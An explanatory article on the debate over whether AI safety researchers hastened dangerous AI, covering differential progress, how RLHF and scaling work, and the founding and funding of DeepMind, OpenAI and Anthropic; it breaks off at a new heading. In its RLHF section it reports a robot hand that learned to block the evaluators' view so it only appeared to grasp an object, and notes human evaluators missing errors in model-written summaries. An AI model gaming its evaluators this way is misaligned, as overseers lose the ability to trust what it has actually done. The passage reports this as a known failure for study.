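# The dispute over whether AI alignment researchers sped up dangerous AI

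## The people, the plan and the methods in dispute

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems, especially those more capable than people, pursue what their developers or users intend. Many who entered the field feared that advanced AI would otherwise end in catastrophe, and several of them later founded or joined the companies that build the most capable models. Some of their colleagues say this brought the danger closer. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, an online forum where much of the field's debate takes place, argued in 2023 that a training method developed by alignment researchers accounted for most of ChatGPT's success. In August 2026, Richard Ngo, a former researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI, extended the criticism to the researchers who scaled up the first large language models and the companies now competing to build more powerful ones. Those criticized reply that the work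 was needed, that others would have done it anyway, or that it left AI in safer hands.

Ngo's complaint is partly about character. In *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization*, Ngo (2026) argues that people who tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals, a tendency he calls pessimization, can't be trusted with great power. He includes his own silence while at OpenAI among the failures. He does not claim to be confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world, because he doesn't trust himself to reason reliably about effects on that scale. The dispute is therefore about trust as well as about how much sooner AI advanced and who caused it, and settling the factual question would not by itself settle the question of trust.

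### Differential progress

Most of the field said its plan was what Ngo sums up as "differentially advancing alignment over capabilities". Capabilities research is work that makes AI systems able to do more, whatever its motive. The idea behind the plan, usually called differential progress, is that dangerous systems and adequate methods for aligning them will both arrive eventually, and a great deal depends on which comes first.

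Under the plan's criterion, a project helps if it brings alignment methods forward by more months than it brings dangerous systems forward. For example, research that gains six months for alignment and one for capabilities adds five months of margin. The plan therefore allowed work that advanced capabilities, as long as it advanced alignment more. This rule is much looser than "don't make AI more powerful" and harder to check.

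It is harder to check because nobody can measure *a* or *c*. Both are guesses about a future that depends on what everyone else does. Researchers choosing projects and donors choosing grants need something easier to judge by, so they came to rely on the label "alignment research" and presumed that work under it had *a* larger than *c*. That presumption is only as reliable as the distinction between the two sorts of research. If a project presented as alignment mostly makes models more useful, then people who took jobs or gave money because of the label have worked against their own aim.

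Ngo thinks this is what happened, and that the distinction has since lost most of its meaning. He also doubts that the plan guided everyone who nominally held it. He thinks differential impact was a background consideration at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early centre of the field. By his account, it became more important once effective altruism, a movement that tries to choose actions by their estimated good consequences, gained influence among alignment researchers. People then had to defend each line of work by its expected effect on the future, and there are so many possible futures that almost any work looks good in some of them.

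The other side mostly doesn't defend the label. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) stands by his own work on the disputed training method but denies that progress on the method is automatically progress on alignment. He writes that research should come with an argument that it addresses important failures. The two sides disagree about whether particular pieces of work met that standard, and following the disagreement requires knowing how the method works.

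### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Developers first train a large language model on a huge body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A model can predict tokens well without being good at answering questions or following instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues call the prediction objective misaligned for this reason in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

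The obvious remedy is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model further to imitate example answers written by people. This works up to a point, but *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that this training treats serious errors, such as invented facts, the same as trivial ones, such as the wrong choice among synonyms. It also pushes the model to reproduce the poor examples along with the good.

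Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the examples with human judgments. Before it was applied to text, Christiano, Leike and colleagues used it with simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They asked people to watch two clips, each one or two seconds long, and pick the better one. With about an hour of this feedback, they trained novel behaviours, such as a backflip, for which it is unclear how to write a scoring rule by hand. The method is attractive because people can recognise a good backflip without being able to perform or specify one. It also took little human time, because people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment and a learned model of their preferences scored the rest.

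For a language model, the procedure usually starts with a version that has already had supervised fine-tuning. Developers sample two answers to the same prompt and ask a person which is better. Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 such comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. To train InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine answers at a time, because one ranking yields many comparisons, from 6 for four answers to 36 for nine.

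Next, the developers train a second network, the reward model, to take a prompt and an answer and output a single number. They choose its parameters so that differences between these numbers predict the human choices. If r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give 50%. A reward gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of −1 gives 27%. Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds of one beating the other. A reward gap of 1 is equivalent to about 174 Elo points. Adding 10 to every score would change no prediction because, as in chess, only the gaps matter.

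Training then lowers the loss, which is the average of −log P over the choices people made. If the reward model scores the preferred answer higher by 1, that comparison adds 0.31 to the loss. If it scores the preferred answer lower by 1, the comparison adds 1.31 and changes the parameters more.

The human choices are noisy. In the summary project, the hired labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. The reward model therefore captures a rough average of one group's opinions. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of a specific set of people, mostly their labellers and themselves, rather than to human values more broadly.

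In the last step the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this would go wrong, because the reward model is only reliable on answers like those it saw in training, and a language model under enough pressure will drift towards strange text that happens to score well. The developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting point. For a prompt x and an answer y, the quantity to maximise is

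R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[ π_new(y | x) / π_start(y | x) ].

Here r is the reward model's score, π_new(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, π_start(y | x) is the probability that the original model gave to it, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting from the original model. With an illustrative β of 0.1, an answer that has become ten times likelier receives a penalty of 0.23, and one that has become a thousand times likelier receives 0.69, so the second change is worth making only if it adds at least that much to the reward model's score. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty is meant to keep the outputs close to the kind the reward model can judge, and to keep the language model trying varied answers when it might otherwise settle on a single one.

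### Why the same method makes a model obedient and useful

The score r stands for whatever the labellers preferred, and nothing in these formulas refers to safety. If the labellers preferred a particular writing style, the same method would train the model to produce it. Ouyang and colleagues counted a model as aligned if it was helpful, honest and harmless, and by helpful they meant that it follows instructions and works out what the user wants. Researchers worried about uncontrollable AI have reason to want models that are helpful in this sense, and so does any company with a product to sell.

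The overlap extends beyond the definition to how the InstructGPT team measured harm. The team used proxies, including a question asking labellers whether an output would be inappropriate coming from a customer assistant. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, the team's models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, and it is hard to say whether that is a gain in honesty or in product quality. The two aims conflict in some cases, such as when a user asks for something dangerous. In those cases, the team had labellers prioritize helpfulness during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

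RLHF is not purely a capabilities method. InstructGPT initially did worse than GPT-3 on several standard language tests. The team called this loss an alignment tax and largely reversed it by mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training. Still, two people could easily disagree about whether the same experiment was alignment or capabilities work. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) describe RLHF as both a basic technique for studying alignment and a practical tool for deployed systems, and call for a critical look at how those roles relate.

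They also explain why few alignment researchers considered RLHF a finished solution. The reward model learns what people approve of, which can differ from what is good. In one case they describe, people judged a robot hand from flat images as it learned to grasp an object, and it learned to move between the viewer and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. People can also misjudge text when the work is too hard to evaluate. Human evaluators given unlimited time still missed more than half of the critical errors in some model-written summaries. Research on supervising AI at tasks that people cannot judge well unaided is called scalable oversight, and Christiano says he worked on RLHF to make that research possible. One point of dispute between the two sides is whether the later research justified the initial work on RLHF.

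### Scaling

The other disputed activity is scaling, which means improving models by using more computing power, more data and more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Scaling takes a good deal of engineering and money but, if it works, no new theory of intelligence. OpenAI's GPT series is the standard example. Ngo describes GPT-1 as mainly the project of Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever, and credits Amodei with the push to scale up to GPT-2 and then GPT-3. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 10,000 specialised chips as part of that push. Before leaving OpenAI, Amodei also released a paper on "scaling laws", which describe how a model's prediction error falls as its size, data and computing power grow. These laws let a company estimate how much a larger model will improve before paying to train it.

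Scaling and RLHF are separate techniques, and a person could favour one without the other. Christiano told Ngo that he did not support the scaling up of GPT-2. But when the two are used together, each increases the benefit of the other. Stiennon and colleagues found that people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, against 43% for a model about ten times larger that had only supervised fine-tuning. A larger model trained with feedback did better again. This result is awkward for someone worried about the pace of AI, because feedback makes each model more useful and bigger models benefit more from it.

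### The main people

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, which worked mostly on the mathematical theory of idealised agents and was deeply pessimistic about attempts to align neural networks. Paul Christiano wrote some of that theory before becoming the leading advocate of aligning AI built by ordinary machine learning. He worked full-time at OpenAI from 2017 to the start of 2021 and later went into government. Dario Amodei, his manager at OpenAI and lead author on the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, now heads Anthropic.

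Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017 and the next year started its larger effort to fine-tune language models on human feedback. He then moved to DeepMind, where he helped start the company's first large language model. While at DeepMind, Jan Leike co-wrote the 2017 RLHF paper with Christiano and Amodei. He took over Christiano's team at OpenAI in 2021 and has since joined Anthropic. The three who worked most directly on RLHF each also proposed a successor to it. Christiano proposed iterated amplification, Irving proposed debate, and Leike proposed recursive reward modelling. All three methods use AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems.

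Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), the largest funder of AI safety work in the period at issue. In 2023, Habryka publicly disputed Christiano's defence of RLHF. He said he had already spent about two years telling people, including Christiano in a few conversations, that RLHF eased a bottleneck in turning language models into products. Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, so he writes about several of these people as a former colleague.

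### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2010 | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman found DeepMind |
| December 2015 | OpenAI opens as a non-profit laboratory |
| June 2017 | Christiano and colleagues publish their RLHF experiments on games and simulated robots |
| 2019 | Irving's team at OpenAI completes its first RLHF project on language models |
| 2020 | OpenAI releases GPT-3 |
| Early 2021 | Christiano leaves OpenAI and Leike takes over his team |
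| 2021 | Amodei and other former OpenAI staff found Anthropic |
| March 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues publish the InstructGPT paper |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 25 January 2023 | Christiano publishes his defence of RLHF research on LessWrong |
| August 2026 | Ngo publishes his account of how alignment researchers advanced capabilities |

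## The charge that safety advocates founded and funded the racing companies

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all got early help from people who feared what advanced AI might do. Critics say these people kept responding to a company they distrusted by starting or funding another one. Elon Musk and Sam Altman launched OpenAI partly because they didn't want Google, which had bought DeepMind, to be the only company to develop advanced AI. Dario Amodei and several colleagues then lost trust in Altman, left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. In 2025, Remmelt Ellen, who has supported research teams at the training programme AI Safety Camp, described a pattern in which founders attract worried engineers and their first funding by talking about safety. In Ellen's account, the company then comes to depend on a big technology firm for computing power and billions of dollars, its safety-minded supporters lose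 faith, and they back the next set of founders.

The charge can hold even if the advocates were sincere. When a reckless company is about to build something dangerous, a more careful competitor looks like an improvement, but competition then pushes both companies to move faster and leaves them less time to check their work.

### OpenAI's founders and their early critics

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, the journalist Steven Levy asked Musk and Altman why they had started it. Musk said they wanted AI to be widespread, and that many AIs were probably better than a few. Altman expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence eventually and promised to make all of it available to everyone. Levy asked whether that would also help a villain. Altman answered that most people are good and that many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor, whereas nothing could counteract a single AI vastly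 more powerful than the rest. Safety was a founding motive, then, but the danger they described mostly concerned who would control AI.

The interview alarmed some of the people whose warnings had helped inspire the project. Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex, quoted these answers and objected that they assumed anyone could control such a system. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who doesn't bother. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. The hope had been that the best researchers would understand the stakes and join Dr. Good, giving him enough of a lead to finish testing. But if Dr. Good publishes everything he learns, he loses that lead, and the most careless person in the world decides how fast AI develops.

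Alexander acknowledged that the argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that a "hard takeoff" is likely, meaning that AI could go from well below human ability to far above it in weeks or months. The second is that such an AI would be difficult to control. He granted that OpenAI's approach makes sense if progress is slow and control is easy. He thought the founders were accepting a risk of extinction to avoid lesser evils, such as a monopoly that a government could break up, and he suspected that they knew this. People in the field had told him that competition was increasing, and he wondered if OpenAI was an act of desperation by people who saw no other way to stay in the race and still do some safety work.

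Some people who worried about AI defended openness. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, wrote that the safety community disagreed about openness and that many people had good reason to fear a concentration of power over AI. Hibbard (2016), replying to Alexander in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, wanted overwhelming public opinion in favour of transparency and against secret, large-scale AI projects.

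OpenAI's founders shared much of Alexander's concern. According to documents from Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind confronted Musk with the essay. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, discussed the same scenario in a 2016 email, which Willison (2024) reproduced. Sutskever accepted that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything helps someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware. He argued that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from the finished technology, and that sharing the science was the right strategy in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes".

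So the founders had understood the objection. But the email is awkward for them, because they had told the public that openness was the safeguard, and in the email Sutskever treats it largely as a way to hire people.

The court record adds two more pieces of evidence about motives. In his original email to Musk proposing the project, Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly can't be stopped from developing AI, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Ngo considers this a central example of what he calls jumping down the slippery slope, which means treating an outcome as so inevitable that one's own contribution hardly matters, and so becoming a major cause of it. One of Ngo's readers thought this was too kind to Altman and that he had simply seen a chance to gain power. The second piece of evidence is an exchange in the 2017 journal of Greg Brockman, another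 of OpenAI's founders. Sutskever insists that they mustn't create artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, before making it act in people's interests. Brockman expects that they will soon look back on the days when their only enemy was DeepMind. Lawyers choose documents to win cases, so this is a skewed sample, but it does show both concern about safety and eagerness to beat DeepMind among the same few people.

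Ben Hoffman, a blogger who knew many of the people involved, objected to OpenAI's existence, whereas Alexander had objected mainly to publishing. Hoffman's *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017) argued that DeepMind had been far enough ahead to slow down and check its work if it thought it was close to something dangerous. That changed once OpenAI became a credible competitor, because each team would fear that the other might release something unsafe first, and so would have a reason to skip precautions. The argument holds even if both teams are sincere. It is stronger the less one trusts DeepMind, since having a rival makes a careless company more dangerous.

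Hoffman considered it more likely, however, that neither company's research had much to do with superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In that case, he thought OpenAI did harm by drawing money, attention and talented people away from places like MIRI. Critics now cite his post as foresight, and his argument about the race has aged well, but in 2017 he wasn't confident that there was a race to worry about. He also reported that he had talked to many people in the field and found nobody willing to say, as their own opinion, that OpenAI as conceived was a good idea.

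In a 2021 argument about the social status of billionaires, Yudkowsky said that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival". He added that nobody involved could reasonably claim to have done anything else as important, a judgment that includes Musk's work on electric cars and rockets. A more moderate critic thought it would have been about as bad if OpenAI had come first and Musk had then founded DeepMind. On that view, the harm came from adding a competitor, whatever its character. The critic conceded that founding OpenAI may not have been a mistake if an arms race was inevitable.

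### The $30 million grant

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, paid over three years. In return, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and, with one other member, took charge of overseeing its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money, and acknowledged that most of OpenAI's work was advancing the state of the art.

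Open Philanthropy thought only a few organisations were both trying to build transformative AI and good enough to succeed, and named OpenAI and DeepMind as the two clearest cases. It believed that if such AI arrived within about twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than any group that only worked on reducing risk, so it was better to be involved with OpenAI. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and press for alignment research, serious analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy also hoped that its association with OpenAI would make worrying about AI respectable and open up careers in safety.

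Three details in the announcement support the critics' case. OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, but Open Philanthropy proposed general support for the whole organisation. Open Philanthropy's view that OpenAI was one of the two leading contenders drew heavily on its technical advisors, who included Amodei and Christiano, both OpenAI employees. At the end, the announcement disclosed that both men lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy deserves credit for publishing all this, but a reader could fairly wonder who was in a position to tell Karnofsky that the grant was a bad idea.

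It was also large by the standards of the field. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) describes an award that October of $3.75 million over three years, an eighth as much. MIRI had received $500,000 the year before. Ngo thinks these amounts reflect conventional prestige. Karnofsky first heard MIRI's arguments in 2007 and remained unconvinced for about eight years, partly because MIRI lacked impressive endorsements. When he changed his mind, he gave most of the money to people with better credentials than those who had been right early.

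People at the time described the board seat as cheap, because $30 million was only 3% of the billion dollars that OpenAI's backers had pledged. Hoffman (2017) disagreed in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, reasoning that if OpenAI hardly needed the money, it must have been getting something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's endorsement. Someone deciding a year later where to work or donate would see OpenAI on the list of safety grants and assume that the experts approved.

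Commenters on the post disliked this kind of reasoning, which treats everything as a social manoeuvre, and offered more innocent explanations. OpenAI might have valued Karnofsky's advice and charged for the seat only so that it could refuse others, or the grant might have been a trial for a longer partnership. One also pointed out that a billion-dollar pledge doesn't mean the money is already in the bank. Hoffman replied that there was a problem either way. If the grant was trivial, he argued, Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI the use of its reputation in exchange for the seat. If the grant mattered, Open Philanthropy had materially enlarged an organisation that was making AI more dangerous.

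The commenter was right about the pledge. TechCrunch later reported that OpenAI had received only $133 million in donations, which would make the grant about 23% of the total. Ngo draws a lesson about reasoning at the margin from the gap between the 3% people thought they were adding and the 23% they added.

A later Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, addressed whether the grant made a difference. One participant, who had reviewed messages from 2016 and discussed the question with Karnofsky, put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at effectively zero. That must be right, since OpenAI had opened more than a year before the grant. The participant thought that without it, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner and brought forward its 2019 fundraising and the creation of its for-profit arm, and that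 its other donors might also have given more.

Another participant suggested thinking of research as drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million, and one ball in a hundred, say, is a breakthrough impressive enough to attract a big investor. The chance of at least one breakthrough in n draws is

P = 1 − 0.99^n.

If OpenAI could count on a billion dollars, it was almost certain to draw a winner even without the 30 extra draws. If it only ever had $133 million, the grant raised its chances from 64% to 74%. The numbers are invented, but the grant's effect depends heavily on whether the pledges were good. A participant who had sat on the board of Vicarious, another AI research company, rejected the analogy. In their experience, investors had paid for an exciting story and modest milestones, and OpenAI, with its famous staff, could have raised $30 million without a breakthrough. That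 account of fundraising seems more realistic, but the grant could still have given OpenAI some extra time as a charity before it needed investors.

Less is known about what the seat achieved. By early 2018, after Musk left, OpenAI listed Karnofsky as one of four board members, alongside Brockman, Sutskever and Altman, so Open Philanthropy had more formal power than it could have expected. According to the person who had spoken to Karnofsky, he made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. The same person said that legal reasons might limit what anyone could share, and that influence on a board is hard to prove anyway. Meanwhile, OpenAI created its for-profit arm, took a billion dollars from Microsoft and sold access to GPT-3, and several of its leading safety researchers concluded that they could do better elsewhere. Karnofsky may have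 softened some of this in private, but it is hard to identify a publicly known decision that he changed.

Karnofsky told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that part of the grant's purpose was to help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early time, and he counted it among the better grants Open Philanthropy had made. He acknowledged that some people believed OpenAI had been bad for the world, but he called that debatable and did not accept it himself. His colleague Alexander Berger, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, had sounded less sure in 2021. Berger mentioned the view of Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, that one of the biggest effects of effective altruists' concern about AI had been to bring about DeepMind and OpenAI and speed up the whole field. Berger didn't endorse this view, but he said he hadn't seen effective altruists grapple with it much.

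### Anthropic

In her book on OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao describes how Anthropic's founders came to leave the company. Amodei and others told individual board members that Altman had settled the Microsoft deal and the release of GPT-3 in advance, while letting people who disagreed believe they still had a say. Amodei raised the idea of leaving with Jared Kaplan, an old friend who had led the work on scaling laws, and then with a small group that included his sister Daniela and OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark. One of those who left told Hao, "we're on a clock". They felt they had to hurry because the scaling laws implied that each generation of models would cost much more to train than the last, so a new company would soon be unable to afford to catch up.

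Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it was too careless, then began by calculating how soon they had to move to compete with it, which illustrates the charge against them. Hao thinks the split was also about power, since Amodei wanted to develop AI according to his own values, and she writes that rivalry was the premise of the company's founding. An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 has said that Hao is not a reliable source on the company, so her account of the motives calls for some caution. It is harder to dispute that the number of companies that talked seriously about AGI and competed at the front of the field rose from two before 2021 to three afterwards.

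Anthropic's first outside money came from people who worried about AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Open Philanthropy's main donor, invested in its first funding round in 2021. Ellen writes that Karnofsky advised Moskovitz to invest. About a year later Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, invested $500 million, by far the largest investment up to then, though his shares carried no votes. FTX collapsed in 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

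Tallinn has defended his investment in Anthropic in detail. He thinks that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that without him venture capitalists would have funded the company from the start, perhaps at a higher valuation. He guesses that the founders didn't want the profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy. His policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, so that he has more to donate if AI advances quickly, when safety work needs the money most. He had doubts at the time, and discussed them with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. It isn't obvious to him that the world would be better if he had declined to invest.

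Tallinn concedes that "it would have happened anyway" is a poor excuse under functional decision theory, which asks you to choose as if you were deciding for everyone who reasons like you. If everybody who gave that excuse had refused, it might not have happened. Wei Dai, a cryptographer and long-standing contributor to the field, had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, and Tallinn took him to be reasoning this way. Dai replied that he wasn't. He doubts that the theory applies to people at all, since human decisions are rarely similar enough to be linked in the way it requires. He declined because he didn't want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans, take part in something he thought increased the risk, or acquire a financial reason to think well of the company.

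Dai's worry about approval matters more if Tallinn is right that venture capitalists would have invested anyway. In that case, the safety-minded investors mainly contributed their reputation, as Hoffman had said about the grant to OpenAI. Tallinn thinks it plausible, though unclear, that being able to point to such investors helped Anthropic's early recruiting. A commenter on the forum post *Dear Anthropic people, please don't release Claude* thought that many newcomers to AI safety felt positively about Anthropic by default because of its association with effective altruism.

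Ellen made the fullest case against the company in a long essay in 2025, in which he called Anthropic's leading researchers "moderate accelerationists". He accused them of five courses of action:

1. They scaled up OpenAI's GPT models before they left to found Anthropic.
2. They founded a company to develop AGI and began competing on capabilities.
3. They lobbied for policies that demanded little of Anthropic, favouring voluntary commitments and opposing parts of SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety.
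4. They built ties with weapons contractors and the US military, including a partnership with the data company Palantir.
5. They promoted cheap fixes for speculative risks while neglecting existing harms that would be expensive to address.

Only the scaling of GPT and the founding of a competitor bear directly on how fast AI advanced, and Ellen thinks each did so much damage that nothing Anthropic did later could make up for it. The lobbying, the military work and the choice of which risks to talk about are evidence about whether the founders deserved the trust people gave them in 2021. Ellen says that his essay is a one-sided countercase, that he skips many nuances and that he gives Anthropic's technical safety work little or no weight. That last choice strongly affects his conclusion, because someone who believes the safety research was valuable would weigh it against the acceleration.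 His essay gives them no way to do that.

The employee who had objected to Hao's reporting made much the same complaint, calling the essay one-sided and uncharitable. They disagreed even about whether Anthropic had published any important safety research, and said they would have quit years ago if they had thought otherwise. They also said they had a lot of non-public information, which may be true but doesn't help readers who don't have it.

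A better reply was that if people who care about safety all stay out of frontier companies, the main effect is that the people who build frontier models care less about the risk. The commenter considered any slowing of progress a smaller effect and thought critics would give up far too much to gain a little time. Ellen asked what difference the careful people had made at OpenAI. He thought that without them a product like ChatGPT might not have appeared when it did, so their effect on the speed of progress was not small. The commenter agreed that releasing GPT-3 had sped things up with no direct benefit to safety, and that Anthropic's leaders had brought AI forward by a significant amount, but argued that an ordinary engineer who took a job there would barely affect the timing and might do some good.

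The two then found that they really disagreed about how likely practical alignment work on current models is to succeed. The commenter thinks it has a fair chance, so it is vital to have people who care about the risk inside the companies that own the models. Ellen thinks it has almost none, and so sees no benefit to weigh against the harm. It therefore makes little sense to argue about the founding of Anthropic separately from this question. People who accept the commenter's premise can agree with nearly every fact in Ellen's account and still be glad that the company exists.

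### Yudkowsky, DeepMind and Musk

Altman, one of the accused, retorted in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding when the subject was far outside respectable opinion, and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman had a motive to say this about his best-known critic, but the facts behind it are mostly sound.

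DeepMind is the clearest example. Hassabis and his co-founder Shane Legg met the investor Peter Thiel in 2010 at an event Thiel hosted jointly with MIRI, where Yudkowsky introduced them. Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed Thiel for *The Infinity Machine*, his book about DeepMind, writes that Yudkowsky's endorsement "meant a lot". Thiel had known Yudkowsky for about six years, and DeepMind was the first company Yudkowsky had recommended to him. But the endorsement was only part of the reason for the investment, which Thiel's colleague Luke Nosek pushed through at their firm, Founders Fund. Tallinn later bought a stake of about 1%. Google acquired DeepMind in 2014, which gave Google the position that made Musk and Altman want a rival.

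Hoffman writes in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that arguments from people like Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom persuaded Musk that AI was dangerous. At first Musk thought a colony on Mars might serve as a refuge. Hassabis told him that AI would follow people there, and Musk decided he had to do something about AI itself. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* also reached other powerful people, and its cover carried an endorsement from Bill Gates. Alexander noticed in 2015 that OpenAI's backers included people who had read Bostrom and were deeply worried.

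Ngo replies that when Yudkowsky and his colleagues first courted rich people in Silicon Valley, it was reasonable to hope that people who had built impressive companies would make useful allies. MIRI was also a different organisation in 2010. It was still called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and had not fully given up its early enthusiasm for speeding up advanced AI. Ngo thinks everyone should have learned from the founding of OpenAI how badly this could go, and he criticises Open Philanthropy, which made its large grant afterwards, more harshly.

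This is a fair point, and Karnofsky did have evidence in 2017 that nobody had in 2010. But it doesn't fully answer Altman's point, because Yudkowsky recommended an AGI company to an investor, which went beyond issuing warnings that other people misused. If the case against Open Philanthropy is that it lent its credibility to people who wanted to build AGI, Yudkowsky did something similar on a smaller scale, and Thiel apparently put some trust in his recommendation.

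One of Ngo's readers argued that if you tell people a technology could decide the future of the world, some will try to build it first, either because they don't believe it's dangerous or because they think it would be safer in their hands. In that case, anyone's successful attempt to publicise the risk would have sped up AI, and it's not clear that a better course was available. We should then expect an audience of thousands to produce a few founders of AI companies, even if most of the audience never starts one. I don't think anyone in the exchange has shown otherwise, though funding a company is still different from warning about the risk.

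### MIRI's own plan to build AGI

Wei Dai's objection to Ngo's account went further than Altman's. Ngo recounts how Karnofsky misjudged AGI for eight years, but Dai objected that Ngo leaves out MIRI, which had spent about as long planning to build a superintelligent AI itself. MIRI wanted a small team, potentially with a single philosopher, to create a "Friendly AI" that could repeatedly improve its own abilities, each improvement making the next one easier. If this went wrong, there would be no second attempt. Dai said that if Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more money in 2016, the money would have funded this plan.

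Ngo answered that he mostly didn't blame Karnofsky for the eight years, but for making a very similar mistake straight afterwards. He also asked what evidence there was that MIRI still intended to build AGI in 2016. Dai gave three pieces of evidence. MIRI had stated the plan around 2013, and he couldn't find a clear retraction until much later. In a conversation after 2016, Jessica Taylor, who worked there from 2015 to 2017, had told him about MIRI's efforts to find recruits for a real attempt at building AGI. He also recalled that by 2016 MIRI was giving up the idea of an AI that would work out humanity's deepest wishes and carry them out, in favour of a more limited one that would perform one decisive task to make the world safe. He thought this change hardly affected his point, since the new plan was still to build AGI. This is reasonable evidence that MIRI still intended to do so, though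 it rests on memory and a private conversation, and it doesn't show how much of MIRI's budget would have gone towards AGI.

Ngo's main reply was that MIRI's plan would have done little harm if it failed. The first step was to solve agent foundations, MIRI's theory of idealised agents. MIRI did not intend to put large amounts of money and computing power into systems it didn't understand. If it never finished the theory, it would never reach the dangerous step, and would have produced only some papers on logic and decision theory. If it did finish, it would understand much more about what it proposed to build.

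The reply has been right so far. MIRI neither finished the theory nor built AGI, and another commenter observed that its attempt to solve alignment, unlike the funding of OpenAI, hadn't made the world's situation significantly worse. Scaling language models had no such safeguard, because each partial success gave the company a more useful product to sell and a reason to build the next model.

But the safeguard works only if the theory completely fails or completely succeeds. If MIRI had got halfway, its theory might have been good enough to build powerful agents but not to direct them. Several of Ngo's critics made versions of this objection, arguing that deep scientific insights apply more widely than engineering work, so a real theory of agency could easily have helped people who wanted more capable AI. One cited Legg's work with Marcus Hutter on defining intelligence, which arguably helped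 clarify what AGI would be, and noted that Legg went on to co-found DeepMind. Ngo accepted that his argument had a gap here, which he had not yet found a way to close, though he said he had intuitions about why theoretical work favours alignment over capabilities more than the alternatives do.

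## The charge that safety-motivated research produced GPT-3 and ChatGPT

Ngo's central accusation is that alignment researchers themselves did much of the research that made AI more capable and called it safety work. In *What just happened?*, he follows a series of projects at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, from the simulated robots of 2017 to the chatbots of 2022. In nearly every one, he finds that somebody known for worrying about AI played a leading role and that there was an argument that the project would help make AI safe.

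Hao, in *Empire of AI*, and Mallaby, in *The Infinity Machine*, noticed the same thing from outside the field. Ngo finds it significant that both did, although he considers their versions only partly true. Some participants dispute details, a few of which matter, but much of the story comes from the participants' own papers and interviews.

### From backflips to GPT-2

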